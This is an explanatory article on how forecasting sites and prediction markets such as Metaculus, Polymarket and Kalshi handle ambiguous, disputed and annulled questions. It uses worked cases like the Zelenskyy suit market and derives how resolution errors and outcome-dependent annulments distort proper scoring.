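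Polymarket publishes clarifications as "additional context", which must not change the question's fundamental intent. Voters are supposed to take them into account. Traders can sell their shares after a clarification, but only at the new price. Someone who bought Yes at 60 cents on a reasonable reading of the question may, a minute after the announcement, hold shares worth 5 cents.

### Bad data, dead sources and wrong resolutions

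Most questions that name a source rely on it to publish a correct figure on time. Good Judgment Open accepts the published figure unless it contains what the site calls plain error, an obvious mistake big enough to change the question's outcome. The thousandfold error in the UN's figure for Pakistan was easy to recognize, but a statistic that merely looks a little high would not qualify.

If a source has shut down or become obsolete, Metaculus tries to replace it with an equivalent one, unless the question's text rules this out. Replacement works only if someone else has measured the same thing, and nobody had measured the US unemployment rate for October 2025. Kalshi's contract terms allow it to wait if it expects late data, or to end the contract early if the agency will not release any.

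Resolvers also make mistakes. Metaculus can re-resolve a question if the first resolution was wrong given the information available at the time. Some questions are written with re-resolution in mind. For example, an election question may resolve on the first reported result, so that forecasters get their scores promptly, and re-resolve if the final count differs. A platform that only keeps scores just has to recalculate its rankings, but a market operator that has already paid out would have to recover money from the winners or compensate the losers itself, as Kalshi did in the Khamenei case.

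### Closing a question retroactively

When an event happens early, neither Metaculus nor Good Judgment Open counts later forecasts, but the two sites score the earlier ones differently.

Good Judgment Open moves the official closing date back to the date of the event and averages each forecaster's scores up to then. It considers forecasts that track events more useful to decision makers than forecasts that track media coverage. Metaculus also stops scoring at the event, but usually gives forecasters only the points they had accumulated by then. If the event happens a quarter of the way through a question, they can earn about a quarter of the possible points. Many forecasters would prefer a retroactive close, which would treat the earlier date as the scheduled one and give them full points. Metaculus generally refuses because closing questions retroactively can break proper scoring.

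To see why, suppose a question is open for two months and, for simplicity, has one forecast each month. A forecaster believes there is a 20% chance that the event will happen in the first month, a 20% chance that it will happen in the second, and a 60% chance that it won't happen at all. The honest forecast at the start is 40%.

With retroactive closing, an event in the first month makes the first forecast the only one, so it counts in full. Otherwise it counts for half, because the site averages it with the second month's forecast. If the forecaster reports q, the first forecast's expected contribution to the final Brier score is

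0.2 × (1 − q)² + 0.2 × ½ × (1 − q)² + 0.6 × ½ × q² = 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.3q².

The expected score is lowest, and therefore best, at a forecast of q = 50%. A forecaster who believes the probability is 40% does better by reporting 50%, because a high forecast counts most when the event happens early.

If the first forecast always counts for half, as under Metaculus' approach, the expression becomes 0.2(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is lowest at the honest 40%. More generally, let p be the forecaster's true probability, a the average weight of the forecast if the event happens, and b its weight if the event doesn't happen. The best report is

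q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b),

and this equals p only if a and b are the same (leaving aside beliefs of 0% and 100%).

Metaculus allows retroactive closing when the timing of an event is unknown but doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose a court could rule on any day this year, and the question is whether it will side with the plaintiff. If an early ruling is no more likely to favor the plaintiff than a late one, a and b are equal and forecasters still do best by reporting their true beliefs. If a question's text provides for retroactive closing in other cases, Metaculus ignores that provision. Metaculus compares its criteria to a contract, so this is an exception, and forecasters who relied on the text could fairly complain. But following the provision would reward people for misreporting their beliefs.

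Good Judgment Open's method has the flaw shown in the two-month example, because one day's forecast carries more weight on a question that closes early. But the method also gives forecasters full credit for predicting an early event.

### Did Zelenskyy wear a suit?

Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy mostly wore military-style clothing after Russia's invasion in 2022. In 2025, a Polymarket question asked whether he would wear a suit before July. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet*, the question would resolve Yes if photographs or video showed him in a suit between May 22 and June 30, and a "consensus of credible reporting" would decide the outcome.

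On June 24, Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket, black trousers and a collared shirt. The BBC and Reuters called it a suit. Traders on the Yes side argued that this was the kind of reporting the rules required. Traders on the No side argued that the outfit lacked features of a traditional suit, such as a tie, and some said the jacket and trousers were not a matching set.

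Users proposed both Yes and No as the outcome, and others disputed both proposals. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports that 93.25% of the voting power in the final vote went to No and 5.44% to Yes. The market resolved No on July 8, after $242 million in trading. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit.

The expert's opinion supports Yes, but the criteria depended on what credible outlets reported, not on tailoring. Yes also had a good case on that test, since two of the world's largest news organizations had used the word "suit". The No side's best reply is that two outlets are not a consensus. The rule defined neither "consensus" nor "suit", so the writer had replaced one vague term with another.

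Yes shares never rose above 20 cents in the final stage. Polymarket Guide takes this as a sign that experienced traders were following earlier resolutions. The price was a forecast of the vote and gave little information about the clothes, since traders could also have thought Zelenskyy was plainly wearing a suit and still bet on No. Someone who was 95% sure about the suit but saw only a 10% chance of a Yes vote would have made money, on average, by selling Yes at 20 cents.

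### Did Strategy sell bitcoin by May 31?

The second dispute was over the plain fact of whether Strategy, Michael Saylor's company, had sold any bitcoin by the May 31 deadline of a 2026 Polymarket question. Strategy is known for buying bitcoin and holding it, but it later disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31.

That looks like a Yes, but users twice proposed No, and others challenged both proposals. No won the final vote with 98.6% of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. Many traders were furious.

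The dispute was over whether it was enough that Strategy had sold bitcoin by the deadline, or whether the public also needed evidence of the sale by then. Strategy could hardly have published a total for the period to May 31 before that day was over, so requiring evidence by the deadline makes the answer No. The vote fits that reading, which is easier to defend as a rule about evidence than as an answer to whether Strategy sold any bitcoin.

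Good Judgment Open could have had trouble with the same question. It dates events by when they happen, not when the media report them, which supports Yes. But by default, it also uses the evidence available when the question's open period ends, which supports No. The question writer could have avoided this conflict by adding "A sale by May 31 counts if Strategy discloses it by June 30." Companies often report transactions after the fact, so a careful writer could have anticipated the problem.

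The suit question would have been harder to fix. A writer could have required a tie, or a matching jacket and trousers, but Zelenskyy might still have worn something that the definition didn't clearly include or exclude.

### Can better wording prevent disputes?

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested whether language models could predict disputes from a market's rules. They retrieved 140,582 Polymarket entries in October 2025 and found that users had disputed 558, or about 0.4%. Sports accounted for 31.5% of the disputed entries, more than politics or cryptocurrency.

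The researchers used nine disputed entries as examples in the prompt and mixed the other 549 with 549 undisputed ones. They asked four models to identify the disputed entries from only the rules and dates. Guessing would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 57%, while GPT-4o was right 40% of the time.

Claude caught about 34% of the disputed markets and wrongly flagged about 20% of the others. Disputes are rare, so at the same rates, screening all 140,582 entries would catch about 190 of the 558 disputed ones and produce roughly 28,000 false alarms. A platform would have to review almost 150 flagged questions to find one that traders would dispute.

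Wen and colleagues conclude that the clarity of the rules doesn't seem to be decisive, and that disputes come mainly from events, such as conflicting reports and late official confirmation. This is evidence against the belief that better wording alone will prevent disputes. The fall in disputes after Polymarket restricted proposals is further evidence, since even a clear question can attract a premature or careless proposal.

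However, the study doesn't show that wording is unimportant. Polymarket controls which markets open on its site, so the sample probably contains few of the worst drafts. The models were also from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better. In addition, a vague word causes trouble only if what happens is a borderline case. Nobody would have disputed the suit market if Zelenskyy had worn fatigues all summer, although the rules would have been just as vague. In June 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported a similar case, in which traders disagreed about whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace. A model can't predict from the rules alone whether such an agreement is coming.

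A direct test would randomly assign similar questions to ordinary or improved wording and count the disputes. But at a dispute rate of 0.4%, it would need thousands of questions in each group to detect even a large effect. Until someone runs such a test, the best case for careful wording comes from individual disputes such as Strategy's, where one more sentence in the question would have settled it.

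Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could judge disputes after they had started. They gave five models with web search the 259 markets that users had disputed and UMA had since resolved with a final decision. Each model answered three times, and the researchers used its majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's resolution in 232 cases, or 89.58%, and the weakest model matched it in 71.43%.

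The researchers relied on the prompt to restrict the models to information from before the vote, so a model could have come across a page that gave the result. They also didn't compare the models with a simple rule, such as following the market price just before the vote. In the suit market, that rule would have given UMA's answer without any reasoning about suits.

Even a fair test of agreement wouldn't measure correctness. Suppose UMA was wrong in 5% of these markets, and each market had only two possible answers. DeepSeek would have been right 94.58% of the time if it disagreed with UMA in all of those cases, but only 84.58% of the time if it repeated all of UMA's mistakes. A model that matched every UMA vote would have counted the minerals deal as made, although Ukraine had not officially made it.

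## Throwing out a question: rules, reasons and rates

When neither Yes nor No would be a fair resolution, the resolver can annul the question. The rules for this differ by platform.

### Ambiguous or Annulled?

Until April 2023, Metaculus labeled every question it couldn't otherwise resolve "Ambiguous". It now uses that label when it is unclear what happened, and "Annulled" when what happened is clear but the question doesn't properly say how to resolve it. Either way, forecasting stops and nobody gets a score. The difference matters mainly to people who want to learn from the failure, since an Ambiguous question may have been well written.

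A question resolves as Ambiguous when there is no clear consensus on the facts, for example because reports conflict or no available source covers the point. The question about Russian troops entering Kyiv failed for this reason.

Metaculus gives three common reasons for the Annulled label. One is underspecification, as when the question about Russia didn't cover a partial mobilization. Administrators first look for a reading that clearly fits the text, and may annul the question if they can't find one. A writer would have to cover every possible outcome to rule out annulment completely, which gets harder the further into the future the question extends.

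Another reason for annulment is a subverted assumption. The writer of the Facebook question didn't know that the feature already existed. The question resolved as Ambiguous, but under the current definitions it looks more like a case for annulment, because the facts were clear. Questions also tend to assume that an agency will keep calculating a statistic in the same way. Writers can prepare for such problems by stating what happens if an assumption fails, even if it is only that Metaculus will annul the question.

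The last reason is imbalanced outcomes. The question about prediction-market losses, for example, had no realistic way to resolve No. Metaculus does accept some questions where a high standard of proof for Yes favors No, as long as there is a clear way to reach either answer.

These categories overlap. If an agency never publishes a figure, a question about it could be Ambiguous, because the evidence is missing, or Annulled, because the question assumed the agency would publish. The missing US unemployment rate for October 2025 fits both. One passage in Metaculus' FAQ still says that underspecified questions can resolve as Ambiguous, so the labels are only a rough guide to what went wrong.

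Labels from before the split are even less informative. *What will the average cost of a ransomware kit be in 2022?* (Stevens, 2022) drew 49 forecasters and resolved as Ambiguous. Perhaps nobody published a reliable average, or perhaps the criteria left unclear what counted as a kit. *Will a technical problem be identified as the cause of the crash* (Metaculus, 2022), about a China Eastern Airlines flight, got the same label two days later. Finding out why old questions failed requires going through them one at a time.

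### Planned annulment

Metaculus annuls some questions by design. A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, and Metaculus offers them in pairs. For example, a forecaster might give one probability that it will rain tomorrow if it rains today, and another if it stays dry today. If it rains today, Metaculus annuls the "stays dry" question and scores the other one on tomorrow's weather. Each pair produces at least one annulment, even if nothing is wrong with the wording.

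In *If there's a fatality from an offensive nuclear detonation by 2024*, Metaculus asked whether its own forecast of such an attack would have been above 20% at some point in the week before it. There was no attack, so Metaculus annulled the question. The 87 people who had forecast on it could have anticipated the annulment, because the condition was in the title.

Planned annulment can still cause trouble if the forecasts influence whether the condition is met. On Manifold, a play-money market, the equivalent of annulment is resolving a market as "N/A". In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, the Manifold user dreev gives the example of someone who creates a market on whether they would be happy with Apple's virtual reality headset, and promises to resolve it N/A if they decide against buying the headset because of the forecasts.

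A trader who thinks there is only a 10% chance that the person will love the headset should bet on No. But if that bet pushes the price so low that the person doesn't buy the headset, the market resolves N/A and the trader earns nothing for being right. If the price recovers and the person buys the headset and loves it, the trader loses money. Pessimists therefore have little reason to bet, and the price stays too high.

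One alternative is to resolve the market at its final price if the person doesn't buy the headset. A trader with enough money could then profit by pushing the price down to 1% and holding it there. dreev doubts anyone would risk this, because the person might buy the headset anyway and enjoy it.

### Who decides, and what forecasters are owed

The competition rules of Metaculus (2025), last modified in June of that year, give the company sole discretion over resolutions. Forecasters can alert the administrators to a problem, but Metaculus asks them to do so at most once a week per question.

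Neither these rules nor the FAQ's guidance on resolution requires administrators to publish a reason when they annul a question, though they can explain themselves in the comments. Metaculus' *Before 2024, will Iran possess enough fissile material to make a warhead?* had 118 forecasters and resolved as Annulled. That label points to a fault in the question, but forecasters can't learn from it what the fault was. It could be anything from a failed assumption to doubt over whether uranium that needed further enrichment would count. A required sentence of explanation would take little effort and give forecasters something specific to challenge.

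Metaculus' higher standard of evidence for late complaints also applies to claims that a resolution was wrong. The higher standard makes sense when the flaw was visible in the question's text all along. It is harsher when an unexpected event exposes the flaw only after forecasting has closed, and the rule makes no exception for that case. The rule also doesn't account for how long people had to find the flaw. In one of Metaculus' 2026 tournaments for bots, each question was open for only an hour and a half.

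Metaculus can re-resolve a question after announcing a tournament's winners, but its general policy is to leave prizes and official placements unchanged. A forecaster who finished second because Metaculus annulled a question they had done well on will probably stay second even if Metaculus later reverses the annulment. Metaculus may offer extra prizes in such cases but doesn't have to. The policy spares winners from having to return money and gives forecasters a strong reason to raise complaints before the announcement.

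Good Judgment Open calls annulment "voiding." When there is substantial controversy or uncertainty about a question's outcome, or about whether a source is credible, its staff can choose to void the question or just post a clarifying note. The FAQ, last updated in June 2024, doesn't describe a separate appeal process.

Good Judgment Open can also avoid voiding a question just because its answer is late. If a tournament ends before the answer is known, staff generally move the question to the next version of that tournament or to a similar one. If a question has no explicit deadline, such as one about who will become prime minister, they extend it while the parties negotiate.

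### Refunds and settlement prices

An N/A resolution on Manifold reverses every trade, including those by people who have already sold their shares. Someone who bought shares for 20 units of play money and sold them for 60 loses the 40 profit, which, according to dreev, always surprises people. Kalshi can instead set a price and pay everyone at that price, as it did after the Super Bowl halftime show.

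Suppose Dana buys a Yes share at 60 cents and Eli buys the matching No share at 40 cents. The price of Yes falls to 26 cents, and then the question proves impossible to resolve. If the market refunds both traders, Dana gets 60 cents and Eli gets 40. If it settles at the last price, Dana gets 26 cents and Eli gets 74. The total is $1 either way, but the refund takes away what Eli gained by predicting the fall.

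The table compares the four platforms. Manifold's entry reflects its users' accounts of how N/A works.

| Platform | Grounds | Who decides | Effect on scores or money | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus (Ambiguous or Annulled) | Unclear facts, a faulty question or an unmet condition | Administrators | No scores | Complaint to the administrators, who expect stronger evidence for flaws first raised after closing |
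| Good Judgment Open (void) | Substantial controversy or uncertainty | Staff | Not spelled out, but a Brier score needs an outcome | Requests to staff; no separate appeal |
| Manifold (N/A) | The creator's judgment, or a condition stated in advance | Usually the question's creator, sometimes moderators | Reverses all trades, including profits already taken | Informal arguments with the creator or moderators |
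| Kalshi (real money) | Ambiguous outcomes or missing data | Markets team, or a committee drawn from the board in disputed cases | Can pay any amount from $0 to $1 per share | Traders can request settlement, but Kalshi decides whether to start a review |

On all four, the platform or its users make the final decision, but Kalshi's traders can complain to a federal regulator, as one did about the halftime show.

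### How often it happens

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8% and uses it as a benchmark for machine-written questions. The main text doesn't give the period or the number of questions the rate covers.

The rate also depends on what is counted. Suppose a site has 1,000 ordinary questions, 50 of them faulty, and 40 conditional pairs that work as intended. The pairs add 80 questions and 40 annulments. The overall rate is then 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%, although only 5% of the ordinary questions failed. Leaving out Ambiguous resolutions would lower the rate.

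Figures for individual tournaments are easier to interpret. In its bot tournament for the first quarter of 2025, Metaculus annulled 15 of 424 questions, or 3.5%. In the January to April 2026 tournament, analyzed in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), it annulled 30 of 327, or 9.2%. The later tournament had a larger share of numeric questions, which may have contributed to the rise. AI tools may also have helped draft some of the questions, so these aren't necessarily rates for human writers alone.

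Ten professional forecasters also answered 100 of the 327 questions in the 2026 figures. Metaculus had picked those 100 at random, apart from some scheduling constraints. Only one of them had to be dropped, compared with 29 of the other 227 (13%). If the 30 dropped questions had been scattered at random, the chance of at most one falling in the professionals' set would have been about 1 in 6,600.

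Metaculus may have checked the professionals' questions more carefully. The professionals also had three days for each question and could discuss it in the comments, so they may have caught problems in time for staff to fix them. Alternatively, many of the 29 failures may have had a single cause, such as one missing data source, in which case a gap this large would be much more likely to arise by chance. The 2025 tournament fits the first two explanations only loosely, because Metaculus annulled 2 of the 100 questions it had hand-picked for professionals, not far below the overall rate of 3.5%. Still, if extra attention does explain most of the gap in 2026, it prevented far more failures than a few more lines of criteria could be expected to prevent.

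Annulment rates by topic or time horizon would help question writers more, but none seem to have been published. Long-range questions probably fail more often, because more can change before they resolve, but this is awkward to measure. Suppose a site has 100 questions due in 2040, and so far 5 have resolved early and 5 have been annulled. Half of the finished questions are annulments, even if the final rate turns out to be 10%. A historical average that includes such questions will overstate the annulment rate.

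### When to annul

The main argument for annulling questions readily is that forecasters shouldn't lose points for a reasonable reading of the text. The crowd forecast on an ambiguous question is also of little use. Suppose one forecaster thought a large partial mobilization would count as a general one and entered 60%, while another thought it wouldn't and entered 5%. Their average, 32.5%, isn't a sensible estimate for either reading.

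Annulment also lets question writers exclude an unlikely outcome that they don't want to ask about. Eliza, a Manifold user, defends N/A for this reason in the comments under dreev's post. She is often interested in whether A or B will happen, not in a remote third possibility that traders find hard to price, so she states in advance that the third outcome means N/A. Similarly, horse-racing bettors want to bet on which horse is fastest, so bookmakers commonly void bets on a horse that doesn't start.

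The most obvious drawback of throwing out a question is that it wastes forecasters' work, as on the Starbucks question. If a tournament often throws out questions, forecasters have less reason to research their answers, and their forecasts get worse even on the questions it keeps.

A more serious problem is that people who were wrong can escape the consequences. dreev imagines a Manifold user who creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets heavily on Yes. If the aliens come, the creator wins a large payout. If they don't, the creator questions whether "aliens" meant extraterrestrials and suggests that resolving the market N/A would be fairest to everyone. That resolution would return everyone's stake, so the traders who bet on No would lose the winnings they were owed.

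Traders can cheat as well as creators. Another commenter, Joshua Wilkes, describes a trader who notices an ambiguity, says nothing, and bets on the reading that pays more. If the creator rules the other way, the trader demands that the question be resolved N/A. Asking for clarification first would be more honest, but on a market it can cost the trader profit, because the answer is public and somebody else may trade on it first.

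dreev therefore treats lobbying for N/A as a sign that the market shouldn't resolve that way. This goes too far, since a trader with a genuine complaint will lobby just as hard as one who is making excuses. Metaculus' rule about late complaints is a better filter. It looks at whether anyone raised the problem before the question closed, when fewer people knew whether an annulment would help them.

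dreev's rule of thumb is more useful. N/A may be the least unfair choice if the ambiguity was no more likely to arise under one outcome than another. Otherwise, the possibility of annulment favors one side and distorts the forecasts. A creator who changed the criteria after people had bet may also have no fair alternative to N/A.

When something only partly happened, a Manifold creator can resolve the market to a probability instead of throwing it out. At 75%, for example, each Yes share pays three-quarters of its full value. A scored platform could do the same by entering 0.75 as the outcome in the Brier formula, but Metaculus' yes/no questions don't offer this. Resolving to a probability lets people's forecasts still count and avoids an all-or-nothing ruling. However, the resolver has to defend the number, and traders who would have argued about Yes or No may argue about 75% or 60% instead.

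Scored platforms can annul questions more readily than markets can, because their annulments don't take winnings from anyone, at least before a tournament has paid its prizes. Even so, the resolver should be able to point to a flaw in the question's text or a gap in the evidence that would justify annulment whichever side benefited.

A flawed question can be hard to handle once a market is under way. According to a commenter on dreev's post, one Manifold market on the 2024 US presidential election had a fixed list of candidates, so nobody could add Kamala Harris after Joe Biden dropped out. The creator was inactive, so moderators stepped in. One suggestion was to resolve the market N/A whoever won, because it had confused hundreds of traders. The moderators chose to resolve it N/A only if Harris won, and changed the title to say so. This preserved the traders' work, but from then on, anyone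 holding Donald Trump shares would be paid if Trump won and refunded if Harris did.

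## How ill-posed questions distort scores

When a resolver can't tell how a question came out, resolving it anyway may score everyone against the wrong outcome, and annulling it may favor some forecasts over others. A wrong resolution usually does more damage than an annulment. Annulments do little harm unless the outcome affects which questions are annulled.

### Scoring against the wrong outcome

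Suppose an event has a true probability q, and a forecaster knows q and reports it. The resolver records the wrong outcome with probability e, whether or not the event happens. A recorded Yes is then either correct, with probability q(1 − e), or wrong, with probability (1 − q)e. Together these make

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = q + e(1 − 2q),

so errors change the chance of a recorded Yes by e(1 − 2q). The forecaster's Brier score is (1 − q)² after a Yes and q² after a No, and the gap between those scores is also 1 − 2q. Multiplying the change in probability by the gap gives the extra penalty the forecaster should expect:

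e(1 − 2q)².

If a forecaster always gives the true probability q, and each question has a probability e of being resolved wrongly, the expected Brier score rises from q(1 − q) to q(1 − q) + e(2q − 1)². For q = 0.95, one wrong resolution in 20 (e = 0.05) nearly doubles this forecaster's expected score, from 0.0475 to 0.0475 + 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.088.

The extra penalty is zero at q = 0.5 and largest near 0 and 1. A forecaster who enters 50% scores 0.25 whatever the resolver decides, so the penalty falls on forecasters who knew enough to be confident.

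Confident forecasters can lose much more under the logarithmic score, the other common proper scoring rule. This score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the recorded outcome, with the sign reversed here so that lower is better. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) uses "exposure" for how far the outcome can push a score from its expected value. The Brier score's exposure is 2q − 1, which never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic score's is ln(q/(1 − q)), which has no upper limit. The extra penalty under the logarithmic score is therefore e(2q − 1) ln(q/(1 − q)). The table gives both penalties when the resolver is wrong 5% of the time.

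| True probability | Brier score without errors | Extra Brier penalty | Log score without errors | Extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.008 | 0.611 | 0.017 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 0.041 | 0.199 | 0.132 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.048 | 0.056 | 0.225 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.008 | 0.345 |

As forecasters become more confident, the Brier penalty levels off at 0.05, while the logarithmic penalty keeps growing. A forecaster who gives the correct answer 99.9% loses 6.9 points on the logarithmic score if the question is resolved wrongly, as much as from entering 50% on ten questions. Wrong resolutions therefore matter more on Metaculus, which uses logarithmic scores, than on Good Judgment Open, which uses Brier scores.

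Forecasters who know the error rate can improve their expected scores slightly by forecasting the chance that the question is recorded as Yes. In the 95% example, that chance is 90.5%, and forecasting it improves the expected Brier score only from 0.088 to 0.086. Forecasters therefore have little incentive to adjust their forecasts this way, but errors can still make comparisons between forecasters unreliable.

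Suppose two people forecast many events that each have a true probability of 95%, and one reports 95% while the other reports 80%. If the resolver makes no errors, the better forecaster leads by 0.15² = 0.0225 per question. At a 5% error rate the lead shrinks to 0.009, and above about 8% the worse forecaster can expect to win, because 80% is then closer to the share of questions the resolver records as Yes. Lower error rates are enough to hide smaller differences between forecasters. If the true probability is 99%, a forecaster who says 95% can expect to beat one who says 99% once the error rate is just above 2%.

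Error rates of that size are plausible. Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 questions that an AI system had resolved. The system gave two the wrong yes-or-no answer and resolved another two that it should have annulled. Two errors in 100 are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and staff on a forecasting platform may do better or worse.

In practice, resolution errors also tend to go in one direction. A resolver who finds no report of an obscure event will usually record No, even if it happened. If the resolver misses a tenth of such events, a forecaster who believes the chance is 60% gets the best expected score by reporting 54%. A well-calibrated forecaster who reports their true beliefs will seem to overestimate how often obscure events happen.

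### Correcting for known errors

People who forecast physical quantities have the same problem, because they check their forecasts against imperfect measurements. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) treats the true and measured values as separate quantities and compares ways to account for the difference. According to *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024), measurement noise generally makes scoring rules favor more spread-out forecasts. The move from 95% to 90.5% is the same effect on a yes-or-no question. Noise can also make rankings unfair when forecasters face different amounts of it, even if the scoring rule still rewards honesty.

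Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a correction for yes-or-no outcomes when the error rates are known. If both kinds of error have probability e, the corrected score is

[(1 − e) × (score for the recorded outcome) − e × (score for the opposite outcome)] / (1 − 2e).

For a 95% forecast and e = 0.05, this gives −0.0475 after a recorded Yes and 0.9525 after a recorded No. Ordinary Brier scores are never negative, but here the negative score offsets the penalty a correct forecast receives when the question is resolved wrongly. Yes is recorded 90.5% of the time, so the average is 0.905 × (−0.0475) + 0.095 × 0.9525 = 0.0475, the same as the forecaster would expect without resolution errors.

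Correcting scores for resolution errors adds luck to each score. It multiplies the gap between a forecast's Yes and No scores by 1/(1 − 2e), where e is the error rate. That factor is 1.11 at a 5% error rate and 1.67 at 20%. At 50%, the recorded outcome contains no information about the event, and the formula divides by zero.

Tournament organizers rarely know their tournament's error rate. Liu and Chen estimate it from how often participants agree, assuming that participants' mistakes are independent given the true answer. They report that the resulting scores were close to participants' true average Brier scores on data from a forecasting competition. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a related method in a project on whether published research findings would replicate.

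This approach doesn't suit ill-posed questions. It assumes that forecasters make independent mistakes, but those who read the same vague sentence are likely to misread it in the same way. It also assumes that error rates are the same across questions, although questions about a football result and the definition of a suit carry very different risks of error.

### Annulments that depend on the outcome

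Random annulment preserves the incentive to report honestly. If a platform annuls the same share of questions whether or not the event happens, every report's expected penalty shrinks by the same factor, so a forecaster who believes the probability is q still does best by reporting q.

Now suppose the platform never annuls a question when the event happens, but annuls it with probability a when it doesn't. A Yes enters the scores with probability q and a No with probability (1 − q)(1 − a). A forecaster who reports r therefore expects a penalty of

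q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)(1 − a)r²,

which is lowest at

r = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − a)).

With q = 0.3 and a = 0.8, the best report is 0.3/0.44, or about 68%. The formula has the same form as the one for retroactive closing because in both cases one outcome counts for more than the other.

Out of 100 such questions, the event would happen in 30. The platform would annul 56 of the other 70 and score the remaining 14 as No. On the 44 scored questions, an expert who honestly entered 30% would average 0.36, and someone who entered 68% would average 0.22. Someone who knew nothing and always entered 50% would average 0.25, beating the honest expert. A chart of forecasts against outcomes would also mislead, because events that the expert put at 30% would seem to happen 68% of the time.

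Two people with the same knowledge of politics could get very different scores if just one of them had studied how the platform annuls questions. That person might notice, for example, that staff accept a news report as proof of a Yes but annul the question when they can't find proof of a No.

Across a whole site, though, the effect is probably small. Suppose each question had a 30% chance of Yes, about 8% were annulled (Metaculus' historical rate), and all the annulled questions would otherwise have resolved No. The forecast with the best expected score would rise only from 30% to 32.6%. The incentive is strong only on questions with a flaw that forecasters can see in advance.

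*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes the score improper. For example, the public tends to judge forecasters after a financial crisis or an earthquake and to ignore the quiet years, which favors people who always predict disaster. The result also covers annulment and retroactive closing.

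In a simulation, they drew 10,000 values and compared the best possible forecaster with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions. Over all the values, the best forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. On only the largest 5% of values, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 compared with 1.35. The reversal went away when the values were easy to predict, so the risk of ranking forecasters wrongly is greatest on questions where even good forecasters are unsure.

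*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what people predicted, not by what happened. A platform could use this to check for biased annulments. If questions the crowd put at 30% resolve Yes 68% of the time, and the platform annulled many others in that group, it should check whether most of the annulled questions would otherwise have resolved the same way. The gap could also mean the crowd was wrong.

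Selecting questions can distort scores even when nobody annuls a question. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests AI models on simulated worlds, where the designers can know each event's true probability. Suppose events of some type have an average probability of 10%, but the designers pick worlds so that the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A forecaster who knows the 10% average but not the selection will score worse than one who always says 50%. Selecting questions by something the forecasters can see, such as the time horizon, doesn't have this effect. When the researchers reweighted one set of questions to offset part of their selection, the ranking of the models hardly changed. Selection may therefore distort scores more than rankings, at least when everyone answers the same questions.

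### Guessing the resolver

Wrong resolutions and biased annulments assume that the event has a true outcome. An ambiguous question may have two, one for each reading.

Take the question "Will a robotaxi service open in Oslo this year?" Everyone agrees there is an 80% chance that a service will open with a safety driver in the car or without one, and a 10% chance that a service will open without one. The question doesn't say whether a service with safety drivers counts. Farah assumes it does and enters 80%. Gus assumes it doesn't and enters 10%. Hana sees both readings, thinks there is a 70% chance that the resolver will count safety drivers, and enters 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% = 59%. Their expected Brier scores depend on the ruling:

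| Forecaster | Safety drivers count | Safety drivers don't count |
|---|---|---|
| Farah (80%) | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Gus (10%) | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Hana (59%) | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The ruling changes Gus's expected score by 0.56. On a clear question, a 10-percentage-point mistake about the chance of a service opening would worsen a forecaster's expected score by only 0.01. Another forecaster, Ivan, wrongly puts the chance of any service opening at 65%, but he has read the resolver's past decisions and knows that safety drivers will count. His expected score is 0.18, better than Hana's 0.20, although Hana knows more about robotaxis.

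If half the forecasters agree with Farah and half with Gus, the crowd average is 45%, which would be a good forecast of the resolution only if the resolver were equally likely to choose each reading. A median can change more abruptly. Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. With equal weights and 100 forecasters split 51–49 in Farah's favor, the median is 80%. If two of them switch to Gus's side, it falls to 10% without any news from Oslo.

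Ambiguity also increases the reward for copying the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that someone who enters the crowd's average forecast scores at least as well as the crowd's average score, whatever the outcome. On a clear question where half the crowd says 40% and half says 50%, the copier's advantage is only 0.0025. On the Oslo question it is 0.1225, so someone who knows nothing about robotaxis can gain a lot by entering 45%.

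Large prizes for the top places encourage the opposite behavior. MacKay notes that players just behind the leader near the end of a tournament have a reason to enter forecasts more extreme than their actual beliefs. An ambiguous question suits them well because they can bet everything on one reading, a gamble that careful forecasters will avoid.

Traders have faced a similar problem with real money. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a $269 million Polymarket contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by April 30, 2026. In early April, the US carried out a rescue operation involving an F-15E fighter jet. Traders broadly agreed that it didn't count, and the price of Yes fell almost to zero, but UMA then resolved the market Yes.

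One test of trading skill compares people's profits with what they would have made if the direction of each bet had been random. In this market, it classes the people who bought No as unskilled, although they were responding sensibly to public information about an unclear rule. According to the paper, there is no known test that separates people who misjudge events from people who misjudge how the rules will apply to them. A ranking based on profits or Brier scores can't separate them either.

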